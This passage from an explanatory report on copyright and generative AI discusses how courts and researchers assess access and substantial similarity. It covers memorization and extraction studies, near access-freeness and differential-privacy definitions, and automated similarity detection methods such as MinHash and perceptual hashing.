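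The effect varied widely between pairs. Ratings for a pair based on *American Gothic* were nearly the same in both groups, while the average for one pair of rugs rose from 3.51 to 4.20. Only two of the eight pairs, both of them rugs, showed a statistically significant difference on their own. Without those two, the overall result was only marginally significant (p = 0.068).

In the second experiment, all 493 participants saw the same pair of photographs and were told that one was a copy of the other and that a finding of substantial similarity could lead to damages. Some read that the original photographer had spent two months preparing the shot, and others that it had taken ten minutes. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average similarity rating was 7.21 in the two-month group and 6.71 in the ten-minute group. In the two-month group, 28.7% of participants gave a 9 or 10, compared with 20.1% in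 the ten-minute group. The photographer's effort should not have mattered, because the Supreme Court had held in *Feist* that hard work alone earns no copyright protection.

Other participants learned either that the copy had reduced sales of the original by more than 60% or that sales had not changed. This made no difference to the ratings. The copyright scholar Rebecca Tushnet, in Jotwell, interpreted this as a moral intuition that market harm does not matter when the copying is otherwise acceptable.

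A shift of 0.33 points on a seven-point scale is small, and the participants rated similarity without deciding whether it was "substantial". Jurors also spend longer on the task and hear far more evidence. The researchers stopped testing the market question after seeing early results and assigned the remaining participants to the test of effort, which makes that test's modest statistical significance (p = 0.030) less convincing.

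Even a small effect could matter in close cases, because a plaintiff can benefit from the same evidence twice. The similarity of the works helps prove copying, and proof of copying then makes the works seem more similar. In the general formula, sim(y, c) rises once the observer believes that y derives from c. The tattoo verdict shows that the effect has limits, since those jurors knew about the tracing.

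### When a model has seen nearly everything

Access matters in this test because most people have never encountered most works. But a model trained on a large part of the public web has processed a great many of them. If a picture was online before training, its owner can plausibly argue that the model had access to it. This makes independent creation hard to show. The Bee Gees could produce witnesses and a work tape, but a model computes each output from parameters fitted to the whole dataset, which leaves no comparable record of where a melody came from.

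Harrison's case weakens the developer's position because good faith is no defense. It could also make users liable. A user may ask a model for an illustration, receive a close copy of a picture they have never seen, and publish it. Unlike Harrison, who could have searched his memory for the Chiffons' song, this user has no memory of the original.

One reply is that access is only evidence of copying. Foong (2025) points out in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models and Copyright Infringement* that a person who reads a book and remembers it does not infringe copyright. The person can be liable only for a later output that is causally linked to what they read. Foong adds that training, unlike reading, involves making actual copies, but that is a separate claim about inputs. How much expression a model retains depends on its design and training, so a work's presence in the training data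 does not establish that a particular output came from it.

Universal access also makes access less informative. Take the earlier figure of one chance match per million independent songs, and suppose that a music model trained on ten million songs. A new song that copied none of them would still be expected to match about ten. Each of the ten owners could prove access and point to a similarity that sounds damning, and all ten would be wrong. Courts that take this seriously would demand much greater similarity from the owners, whereas the inverse ratio rule would have demanded less. (The calculation treats all songs alike. A famous song that appears thousands of times in the data is a much more likely source than an obscure one.)

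Unlike Harrison, developers can also search a dataset for evidence. A developer with complete records could show that a work was absent. It could also train only on licensed and public-domain material, which would rule out access to most other works. This defense is limited because, in the retraining experiments described earlier, models still produced passages that researchers had deleted when near-duplicates remained, and under American law copying from a copy is still copying. A developer would therefore have to search for quotations and variants as well as the work itself, or find some way to measure whether the output depended on the work. Computer scientists have tried to define such dependence mathematically.

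These replies are strongest for short or conventional works. They help a developer much less with several paragraphs of distinctive prose, where the similarity itself proves copying.

### Rulings on AI outputs

A German court reasoned in this way in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were too long and complex for chance to explain the match. It concluded that the model had memorized them, and that both the memorization and the outputs infringed copyright. It held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who had typed the prompts. (A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, an English court had held that an image model which stores no copies of its training pictures is not itself an infringing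 copy.)

In 2026, a Munich court also ruled against Suno, whose model generates music. Copyhype (2026) wrote at the end of July that the ruling's text was not yet public and that Suno could appeal. According to the first-hand reports Copyhype relied on, the court held that outputs available in Germany can infringe copyright there even when the company is foreign. The court reportedly also found that the training was not fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without consent.

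Lyrics are an easy case for the causal condition, and summaries are harder. In October 2025, the New York federal judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, including a summary of *A Game of Thrones*. A summary can repeat an author's plot, characters and setting without repeating any sentences, and copyright can protect those elements when they are detailed enough.

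Stein decided only that the claim could go forward, not that OpenAI had infringed, and he left fair use for later. The source of the summary could also become an issue, because fan sites and encyclopedias retell Martin's plots at length. A model trained on those retellings could summarize the novel without having been trained on it, although that might still be indirect copying of Martin's expression.

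Programmers suing over GitHub's AI coding tool tried to avoid the similarity question by relying on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing an author's name or license terms from a work in certain circumstances. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claim in September 2026, as Brachmann (2026) reported in *Other Barks & Bites for Friday, September 18*.

In *Disney v. Midjourney*, the largest pending case about pictures, Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios are suing the maker of an image generator in California over pictures of their characters. Access is unlikely to be hard to prove for characters as famous as Darth Vader, but the studios will be able to check the training data. On September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement on how Midjourney must hand over that data (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026).

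Midjourney must identify everywhere it stores the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. It must then copy all the data, including captions, metadata and any embedding vectors (lists of numbers representing each item's content) that it kept, into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney left nothing out, and the studios may question that person. The captions could be especially useful because they may show whether the model learned to connect a character's name with the studios' pictures.

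The parties also dispute who is responsible when a user types the prompt. In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to reject the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement, citing a Supreme Court decision from March that limited the liability of internet providers. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. In mid-October, PayAuthors listed the motion as pending.

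## Defining dependence on training data mathematically

Access proves little about a model that has processed most of the public web, so a court would learn more from knowing whether the model would have produced the same output without the work in question. Computer scientists have formalized this question in several ways. Most of their definitions compare the model with a baseline that the work could not have influenced, and differ mainly in their choice of baseline.

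### Extractable memorization

Extraction means getting training text out of a model through its outputs. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) distinguishes it from memorization, which also covers text recoverable by examining the model in other ways. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) gives a widely used definition in which a passage is extractable if it follows some prefix in the training data and the model, given that prefix, reproduces it by choosing the most probable token at every step. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* treats tests of this type as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, since an attacker may not have the exact prefix.

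This definition has no baseline. A model that completes "as busy as a" with "bee" satisfies it if the phrase was in the training data, although any competent model would do the same.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) measured how much this matters for OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data ends in December 2023. The test used 5,000 passages from older Wikipedia entries, which were in the training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which were not. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorized. About a quarter of the apparent memorization would therefore be expected even in text the model had never seen. When the test required the next 50 tokens to match, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage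 that turned out to be in the training data.

The paper concludes that a claim of memorization needs a matched comparison. Researchers compare the probability the model gives to a passage with the probabilities it gives to similar passages outside its training data. The passage counts as memorized only if its probability is clearly higher.

For a single book, the baseline can be a later book by the same author. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on *The Hunger Games* but not on *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after the training data ended. The later novel quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had seen, so the researchers removed such quotations. They then set the threshold at the highest probability the model gave to any remaining 50-token passage in the later novel. By this test, Llama had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. With other pairs of books, the figures were 68.5% for *The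 Da Vinci Code*, 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost nothing for *Killer Instinct*.

A threshold taken from one comparison book does not guarantee an error rate, because the older book may contain passages more predictable than anything in the newer one. Still, the results do not depend much on the threshold's exact value. When the researchers made it 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed.

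The thresholds were extremely low, between 10^(−27) and 10^(−21). To have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10^(−21), a user would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The paper therefore adds a second condition. If p is the probability of producing the passage in one attempt, τ the matched threshold, n the number of attempts allowed and δ the acceptable chance of failure, then the passage is extractably memorized when

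> p > τ and 1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ 1 − δ

With n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, p must be at least about 3 in 100,000. By this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word. The figure rises to 18.7% for near-verbatim extraction, which allows up to five changed, added or missing tokens in each 50-token passage.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* also rejects the view that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, which rests partly on the retraining experiment described earlier. It objects that near-duplicates of the deleted passages remained in the data, so the models had in effect trained on those passages. When a model recites a long, distinctive text, this is therefore still strong evidence that it trained on the text in some form, even if the recitation does not show which document the text came from.

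### Leaving the work out of training

A matched comparison sets one passage against other passages. Counterfactual memorization instead sets a model that trained on the passage against a model that did not:

> mem(x) = average performance on x after training with x − average performance on x after training without x

Performance could mean the probability of generating x. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured it as the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. For each of three collections of about 2.1 million documents, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the collection. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document in a collection.

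Unusual text scored highest. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, which means training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. A news story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Two stock-market notices that followed the same template scored only 0.04 each, because a model could learn the template from many other notices.

A model can sometimes recite a text that has a low score. Suppose 200 websites carry the lyrics of one song. Deleting any one page changes almost nothing, so every page scores near zero, even though the model may be able to recite all the lyrics. To find out whether the model depends on the song, the researchers would have to delete all 200 pages. Anyone who asks what a model would do "without the work" has to decide how much to remove, and this problem applies to every definition below.

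The method is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues could train 400 models because each had only about 112 million parameters, but training a leading model 400 times to settle a lawsuit would be impractical. Their models went through the data 60 times, far more often than large models usually do, so the scores do not apply to commercial systems.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues use a similar comparison to limit copying in advance. Their definition, near access-freeness, starts with a "safe" model for each copyrighted work c, written safe_c and trained without access to c. The obvious way to get this model is to delete everything that contains c from the dataset and retrain.

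The next step compares the real model p with the safe model on a prompt x. For each possible output y, one divides the probability under p by the probability under safe_c. The model is k-near access-free if

> log₂ [p(y | x) ÷ safe_c(y | x)] ≤ k

for every work c, every prompt x and every output y that p can produce. The largest value of the left side is a measure of divergence, meaning how far apart two probability distributions are. The condition says that no output is more than 2^k times as likely under the real model as under the safe one.

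Adding up the probabilities of all outputs that are similar to c gives the guarantee:

> p(similar to c | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_c(similar to c | x)

The bound holds for any set of outputs, so nobody has to choose a similarity measure first. It applies to whatever set of outputs a court would count as substantially similar to c. The safe model never had access to c, so it should rarely produce anything in that set, and any resemblance is a coincidence.

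Suppose k = 10 and the safe model would produce something similar to a certain novel once in a billion tries. Since 2^10 is 1,024, the real model may do so with a probability of up to about one in a million per prompt. That is a small risk for a single user, but over a million prompts the bounds add up to about 1, which places no limit on the overall probability. If each prompt reached the maximum and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one similar output would be about 64%, compared with 0.1% for the safe model.

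How large k may be depends on how much information the work contains. In an experiment with small pictures, Vyas and colleagues obtained k ≈ 501, which allows the probability of producing a given picture to increase by a factor of up to 2^501. But they estimated that a safe model would produce a given picture exactly with a probability of roughly 2^(−7680), so the bound was far below 2^(−7000). For a 300-character poem at one bit per character, the rough figure used earlier for English prose, the same k would guarantee nothing because the bound would exceed 1.

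Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues use only two. They split the dataset in half, ideally so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, and train a model on each. For any work, at least one of the two models has never seen it. The final model gives each output the lower of the two probabilities and then rescales them to add up to 100%. In this simplified example, each half contains one work that its model has memorized:

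| Output | First model | Second model | Lower of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Work B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Both original models copy half the time, but the combined model never does. The other outputs become twice as likely, so k = 1.

A variant draws outputs from a model trained on all the data and rejects any that are too much more likely under that model than under the safe models. Vyas and colleagues tested it by adding many copies of two pictures to a standard image dataset. The original model often reproduced those pictures, but they sampled 2,000 images from the filtered model and none reproduced either picture. The filter rejected only 3.5% of outputs.

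*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) develops a more practical version for language models. Its safe model is small and trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method blends the safe model's probabilities with those of a large, riskier model, staying as close to the large model as a budget for divergence from the safe model allows. Unused budget carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks like something the large model has memorized, such as the opening of a famous novel, the method starts with a smaller budget.

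The researchers tested this on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. With Llama 3.1 70B as the large model, they could remove at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models and still get much better text than the safe model writes alone. On a factual accuracy test, the safe model scored 0.09 and the blend scored 0.53. Generation was about 1.1 times slower.

These results are better evidence of protection than the formal guarantee. He and colleagues tried budgets of 0.1 to 20 per token over 200 tokens, or 20 to 4,000 in total. Even 20 bits of worst-case divergence would allow a millionfold increase in the probability of an output. Their main version also limits only the average divergence, so a few outputs can far exceed the budget.

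### How a near access-free model can still copy

Cohen proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still reproduce its training data word for word. One proof uses the method that takes the lower of two probabilities. In this proof, a training procedure stores each work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the stored work, and otherwise it behaves normally.

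Suppose that only the first half of the data contains Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, and a user asks for rhyming advice about getting through life. The first model gives the book a probability of 100% and every other output zero. The second model, trained without the book, still gives every possible text some tiny probability, say 10^(−30) for this one. The lower of the two probabilities is 10^(−30) for the book and zero for everything else. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 100%, the book has a probability of 100%.

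The method still meets its guarantee because the guarantee requires only some value of k for each prompt, and for this prompt k is about 100. Cohen's second proof shows that training data can leak even if a developer requires one small k for all prompts. In that proof, the safe model outputs fair coin tosses, while the real model outputs tosses with a slight bias that encodes the training data. With k = 0.1, a prompt asking for the 500th bit of the dataset could return a 1 about 53.6% of the time if that bit is 1, and 46.4% if it is 0. One answer reveals very little, but after ten thousand answers the user can be almost certain of the bit and can then move on to the next.

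No sensible developer would build either model, so the proofs show what the definition permits, not how ordinary models behave. Cohen expects near access-freeness to give useful protection in many natural settings, but he also reviews an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2024) on image models that use a filter of this kind. The attackers raised their success rate from 0.40% to 13.64% by prompting repeatedly with a picture's original caption and keeping the closest result. With specially optimized prompts, the rate rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. The filter they tested differed from the published one because it accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of applying a fixed k, but Cohen still considers the attack strong evidence of weakness.

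### Blameless users and clean rooms

Cohen calls a training method tainted if one fixed strategy lets a user copy from any dataset while knowing only the ideas of a work in it. The lookup table is an example. Such a user can't be at fault, because nobody could know the wording of every work in every possible dataset. Cohen argues that a good definition must exclude tainted methods, but near access-freeness doesn't exclude them.

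No definition can protect every user, since anyone can paste a poem into a prompt and ask the model to repeat it. Cohen therefore aims to protect blameless users, who do not cause the copying themselves. To define them, he borrows the idea of a clean room, in which engineers who have never seen a product build a compatible one from a description of what it does. (The programmers who rewrote Altai's code without looking at the copied version worked in much this way.)

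For each copyrighted work c, Cohen imagines that the developer had removed c, and everything derived from it, before training. The same user then works with the resulting model. Two definitions follow:

A user is β-blameless if, for every c, the user's final work in this clean room would have a probability of at most β of being similar to c or to any copyrighted work that the dataset gives no access to.

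A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model has at most probability κ of producing something similar to a copyrighted work.

The definitions apply to the user's final output, so material leaked gradually over many prompts counts. They also account for what the user already knows. A children's author who owns *Green Eggs and Ham* can be blameless as long as she would avoid copying it when using a model that wasn't trained on it. Cohen proves that, under mild assumptions, no tainted method is clean.

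### Differential privacy and duplicates

Cohen's main positive result relies on differential privacy, a standard for limiting how much any one item in a dataset can affect the result of a computation. In training, developers usually achieve it by capping the effect of each example and adding random noise. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by one item and any set S of possible models,

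> P(model from the first dataset is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from the second dataset is in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. The definition resembles near access-freeness but applies to the whole model rather than to one output at a time. The same limit holds whatever a user does with the model afterwards, no matter how many prompts they use.

The theorem also requires the dataset to be "golden", meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. A golden dataset could contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or a parody of the cover, but not both. It could contain any number of *Mona Lisa* parodies that don't borrow from each other, because the painting is out of copyright.

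The proof is short. In a golden dataset, removing a work and everything derived from it means removing at most one item. Differential privacy then says that the user is at most e^ε times as likely to copy that work as in the clean room, plus δ. Adding this up over all N copyrighted works to which the dataset gives access, and allowing β for works outside it, gives

> κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

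The multiplication by N makes this bound weak. With ε = 5 and δ = 0, it gives these limits on the probability of copying:

| β, the user's risk in the clean room | 20,000 works | 200,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | No limit | No limit |
| One in a billion | 0.3% | 3% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0003% | 0.003% |

Cohen conjectures that a careful user could reach one in a million or one in a billion. For a novelist who wants κ = 10^(−9) with 200,000 works and ε = 5, he puts the necessary β at about 10^(−15), but the formula requires about 3 × 10^(−17). The formula is also very sensitive to δ. A value of 10^(−5), which is common in experiments, makes N × δ equal to 2 for 200,000 works, so the theorem gives no guarantee, however careful the user is. Cohen calls the result mostly theoretical, though he expects that the factor N could be reduced a lot, because a user who wants a photorealistic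 bird would not draw the Cat in the Hat.

Duplicates weaken the guarantee even more. If three items derive from the same work, removing the work changes three items, and the factor rises from e^5 ≈ 148 to e^15 ≈ 3.3 million. Ordinary deduplication software can't ensure that a dataset is golden, because a parody and a translation may share protected expression but few words. Cohen thinks it is hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose model, but feasible, though expensive, to build one with tens of thousands of items. The smaller dataset would be enough to adapt an existing model to a narrower task, but the theorem would then cover only the data used for the adaptation. The existing model might already have memorized other works.

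Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits that he has no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, except that they seem to do so every day. He therefore proposes deciding who pays by examining the training data rather than by assigning blame. If experts found that the copied work appeared too often in the data, the company would compensate the copyright owner.

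### Objections from copyright law

In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue that near access-freeness and differential privacy are both too strict and too lenient to decide copyright cases. They are too strict because they limit any influence of a work, while copyright law permits and even encourages many kinds of influence. A model may use the facts in a biography or the plot idea of a play, and it may write a parody.

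Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that near access-freeness makes it difficult to allow a parody of a song, even if the developer chooses a safe model for the song that can produce the parody. The definition compares the final model with the safe model for every protected work, not just the song. If the safe model for some unrelated novel wasn't trained on the song, it will almost never produce the parody, so the final model can't produce it often either.

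The definitions are too lenient when protected expression reaches the model through another work. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince, and Andy Warhol made a series of portraits from her photograph. If only the photograph were deleted from the dataset, the resulting "safe" model could still learn what was original in the photograph from the portraits and reproduce it.

Cohen agrees with both points but calls the claim that copyright reduces to privacy a straw man. He wants a condition that is sufficient to prevent copying, so it can be too strict but not too lenient. He deals with the Warhol problem by removing all works derived from c along with c itself. This works in theory because he assumes a complete map of which works derive from which. A developer would have to create that map, and courts often disagree about whether one work derives from another. The same problem affects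 safe models that train only on licensed text, as in the method of He and colleagues, since a licensed parody may contain expression from a work that nobody licensed.

In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that near access-freeness is based on a misunderstanding of copyright law. The law excuses a defendant who did not copy, but not one who copied a work and would otherwise have copied it "from somewhere else". Suppose a model reproduces a newspaper article, and a model trained without the newspaper's website would have reproduced it from a blog. Comparing the two models' outputs shows no difference, but the first model's output is still a copy of the article.

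Cohen largely concedes this. If an output is substantially similar to a work in the training data, the developer had access to that work, and a calculation about a hypothetical model is no defense. He thinks near access-freeness is valuable because it makes similar outputs rare. The definition is therefore more useful to a developer before release than in court.

### Access and similarity as games

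The definitions from near access-freeness onward limit what users can get out of a model. In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues instead ask what the model itself contains, and describe the evidence as two games between a copyright owner and a developer.

In the access game, the developer tosses a coin. On heads, it trains on a dataset that includes items with the owner's protected expression, and on tails it trains on the same dataset without those items. The owner receives the model, the work and the rest of the dataset, and must guess how the coin landed. An accusation is convincing if the owner's test detects training on the work at a high rate α and raises false alarms at a low rate β, which is unrelated to Cohen's β. A developer is protected if no test with a false alarm rate of at most β can detect more than a small share α of real cases.

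In the similarity game, the developer trains a model on the work, and the owner tries to reconstruct the work from the model. The owner starts with only partial information about the work, such as a caption. The owner wins if the reconstruction is close enough to the original by an agreed similarity measure. The developer is protected if no reconstruction method gives the owner more than a small chance of winning.

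This format lets an outsider check a developer's claims. If a developer says that no test can detect more than 5% of cases at a false alarm rate of 1%, a single better test disproves the claim. The access game matters less when a court can order the developer to hand over the training data, as in the Midjourney case. The similarity game needs its own baseline, because a detailed enough caption would let the owner reconstruct the picture without the model.

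Saha and colleagues prove that differential privacy limits success in both games and that near access-freeness does not. Their second proof extends Cohen's by showing that small leaks in each answer eventually reveal both whether a work was in the training data and what it contains. They also trained Llama 2 7B and the image generator Stable Diffusion further on small datasets and attacked the resulting models. Filtering outputs with one of the methods of Vyas and colleagues made little difference, even at strict settings, while differentially private training clearly reduced the success of both attacks. Private training also lowered output quality somewhat. On one set of pictures, an automatic quality score fell from 0.812 to 0.729 at ε = 5.

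The experiments support differential privacy in practice more than they support the theorem. At ε = 5 and a false alarm rate of 1%, the formula caps the detection rate at e^5 × 1%, or about 148%, which has no effect because a rate can't exceed 100%. Some of the models used ε = 50, which makes the cap even higher. The comparison is also a little unfair to Vyas and colleagues, who never tried to hide which works a model had trained on. They acknowledge that a model could store its whole training set and still satisfy their definition, as long as it doesn't output the protected parts.

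Storage alone would matter if courts treated a model as a copy of the works it has memorized. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* points out that this treatment would expose companies that publish their models for download to more liability than companies that keep them on their own servers, and finds no good policy reason for the difference.

### Resemblance that would have arisen anyway

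All of these definitions measure the effect of training on the work. If training on it had no effect, there is no dependence to measure, however close the resemblance is.

In the invented case of the synthetic voice, the company never used the broadcaster's recordings, so excluding them does not change the training data. The safe model is therefore identical to the real model, and k = 0. The counterfactual effect of her broadcasts is also zero, and nobody could win the access game, because the training data is the same whichever way the coin lands. Every measure shows no dependence on her recordings, although 80 out of 100 regular listeners think they hear her.

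Simple works cause a similar problem. The one-letter logo in the earlier example had only 2,600 possible designs. A safe model that chose among them at random would match a given company's logo once in 2,600 tries, and with k = 10 the real model could do so 39% of the time. Even with k = 0, a service that produced thousands of logos a day would match that company's logo regularly. Buyers could confuse the two businesses whether or not the model had seen the first company's logo. Vyas and colleagues state that their method does not address trademarks.

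Clean-room protection comes closest to covering such cases because it also counts resemblance to works outside the dataset. But it assumes that the user keeps the risk of resemblance below β. If a user's output would resemble a protected work even in the clean room, the user is not blameless, so the guarantee does not apply.

Removing one work at a time can also miss the combined effect of many works. A model trained on 500 paintings by one artist may imitate her style almost as well when any one of them is left out. Vyas and colleagues consider this the right result, since copyright protects each painting but not the style they share, though the artist may still lose commissions to the model.

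## Measuring similarity by machine

A program can compute a similarity score for everything a model produces because the score requires only an output and a reference, whereas measuring dependence on training data requires the data itself or a second model for comparison. The simplest programs look for near-duplicates, items that match except for small changes.

### Two short sentences

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Counted in words, the edit distance between "The old dog slept by the warm fire" and "The old cat slept by the warm stove" is 2, because only "dog" and "fire" have to change.

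Another method breaks each text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Each sentence contains seven 2-grams, such as "the old" and "old dog". Four appear in both sentences, which together contain ten distinct 2-grams. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared n-grams divided by the number of distinct n-grams across both texts, or 4/10 = 0.4. It would be 0.56 with single words and 0.2 with 3-grams, so a threshold for Jaccard similarity means little without a specified n.

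The two measures can disagree sharply, as three comparisons with the sentence about the dog show.

| Second sentence | Edit distance in words | Jaccard similarity of 2-grams |
|---|---|---|
| The old cat slept by the warm stove | 2 | 0.4 |
| By the warm fire the old dog slept | 8 | 0.75 |
| An elderly hound dozed beside a blazing hearth | 8 | 0 |

The reordered sentence has the same edit distance from the original as a sentence that shares no words with it. Jaccard similarity detects the reordered sentence, but neither measure detects the paraphrase. Jaccard similarity also misses short quotations in long texts. If a 10,000-word report contains a copied 100-word paragraph, the paragraph and the report have a similarity of only about 0.01. Programs that look for quotations therefore compare passages instead of whole documents.

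### Searching a large collection

Comparing a new text with every text in a large collection is slow. MinHash makes the search much faster. The computer scientist Andrei Broder developed it in the 1990s to find duplicate web pages for the search engine AltaVista.

It uses hash functions, each of which turns an n-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for that n-gram. The program computes this number for every n-gram in a text and keeps only the smallest. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. For example, the sentences about the dog and the cat contain ten different 2-grams between them, and each is equally likely to receive the smallest number overall. The sentences' smallest numbers match only if the 2-gram that receives it is one of the four they share, so the probability is 4/10.

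With 100 hash functions, each text gets a list of 100 numbers, and the lists for these two sentences would agree in about 40 places. The program then cuts each list into b bands of r numbers and treats two texts as a possible match if at least one band agrees completely. If the texts have similarity s, all r numbers in a given band agree with probability s^r. No band agrees with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the probability of a possible match is

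> P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The choice of r and b determines which pairs the program finds:

| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | almost 0% |

The program stores every band in an index, so with 20 bands a new text needs only 20 lookups, however large the collection is. Some of the possible matches it finds will be false, and a full comparison must then rule them out. If a collection held 100 million texts and each had a similarity of 0.1 to the new one, there would be about 20,000 of these false matches. With 10 bands of 10 there would be almost none, but the program would miss about a third of the pairs with a similarity of 0.8.

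### Pictures and embeddings

Saving a photograph at a lower quality changes most of the file, so comparing files byte by byte misses even obvious copies. A perceptual hash is a short code that changes little when the picture changes little. One common version shrinks the picture to a gray grid nine pixels wide and eight high, and records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbor on the right. This gives eight comparisons in each of eight rows, or 64 bits. Two pictures match if their codes differ in, say, ten bits or fewer.

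This method finds resized, compressed and slightly recolored copies, but it usually misses mirrored, heavily cropped or redrawn ones. It can also match unrelated pictures with similar patterns of light and dark. If the bits were random, about one unrelated pair in 100 million would differ in ten bits or fewer. Real pictures share many patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground, so the true rate is higher.

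Embeddings, such as the CLIP lists described earlier, compare content instead. Developers train a neural network so that texts or pictures with similar content get similar lists of numbers. Programs usually compare two lists a and b by their cosine similarity,

> s(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where a · b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a as an arrow in space. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. An embedding would probably connect the old dog with the elderly hound, which n-grams cannot do, but it would also give a fairly high score to two independent stories about dogs by a fire. Programs that compare voices, faces or artistic styles often use embeddings too.

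### False matches in large catalogs

Suppose a detector wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million. A company that checks an output against 100 million references would then get about 100 false matches for that output. For only one output in a hundred to have a false match, the detector could make no more than one error in ten billion comparisons.

The company could instead shorten the catalog. With 1,000 famous characters as references, the original detector would produce a false match on about one output in a thousand, but it would not check for resemblance to everyone else's work.

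False matches also cause trouble when violations are rare. Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 breaks the rule, and that a filter flags 95% of violations and 1% of all other outputs. In a million outputs, the numbers would be:

| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 100 | 95 |
| Do not break the rule | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged outputs (0.94%) are violations, so a reviewer would have to check about 106 flagged outputs, on average, to find one. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 lawful outputs. Running the flagged outputs through a second filter with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to 47%, but only if the two filters' errors were independent. In practice, both filters are likely to misjudge many of the same pictures.

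Detectors do better when a person has already chosen what to compare. *AMCR* (2025) assumes that a copyright holder has noticed a suspicious picture and names the protected picture it resembles. The program scores that pair and reports infringement if the score passes a threshold. If half of the pairs that copyright holders submit are violations, about 99% of the flags raised by the filter in the example would be correct. This estimate is optimistic, because the lawful pictures they submit also look suspicious. If the filter wrongly flagged 20% of those, 83% of its flags would be correct. A program can therefore be useful in a dispute even if it is nearly useless for screening everything a model produces.

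*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* proposes comparing whole collections of pictures instead of pairs. The test measures how far the embeddings of a generator's pictures differ, as a group, from those of human works. It then shuffles the two groups together many times to estimate how often chance would produce so large a difference. Five to ten pictures from each group are often enough. But a generator whose pictures differ from human art as a group can still copy a painting once in every thousand tries, and the owner of that painting needs to know about that one output.

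### Plots and characters

Copyright can protect a detailed plot or a developed character, but measures of wording do not detect copying of either. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tested language models for copied wording and for copied plots and characters. To test for copied wording, they gave the models 200 words from a novel and compared the continuation with the novel's next 50 words. They scored the match with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They counted any score above 0.8 as literal copying.

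In the benchmark's test for copied content, models received an opening based on an event in one of 118 novels and had to write an original story. GPT-4 had listed each novel's key events from a study guide, and a smaller language model checked which of them appeared in the new story. Another program looked for the characters' names. The benchmark counted a story as copying if it shared more than five events or more than three characters with the novel, excluding characters named in the prompt.

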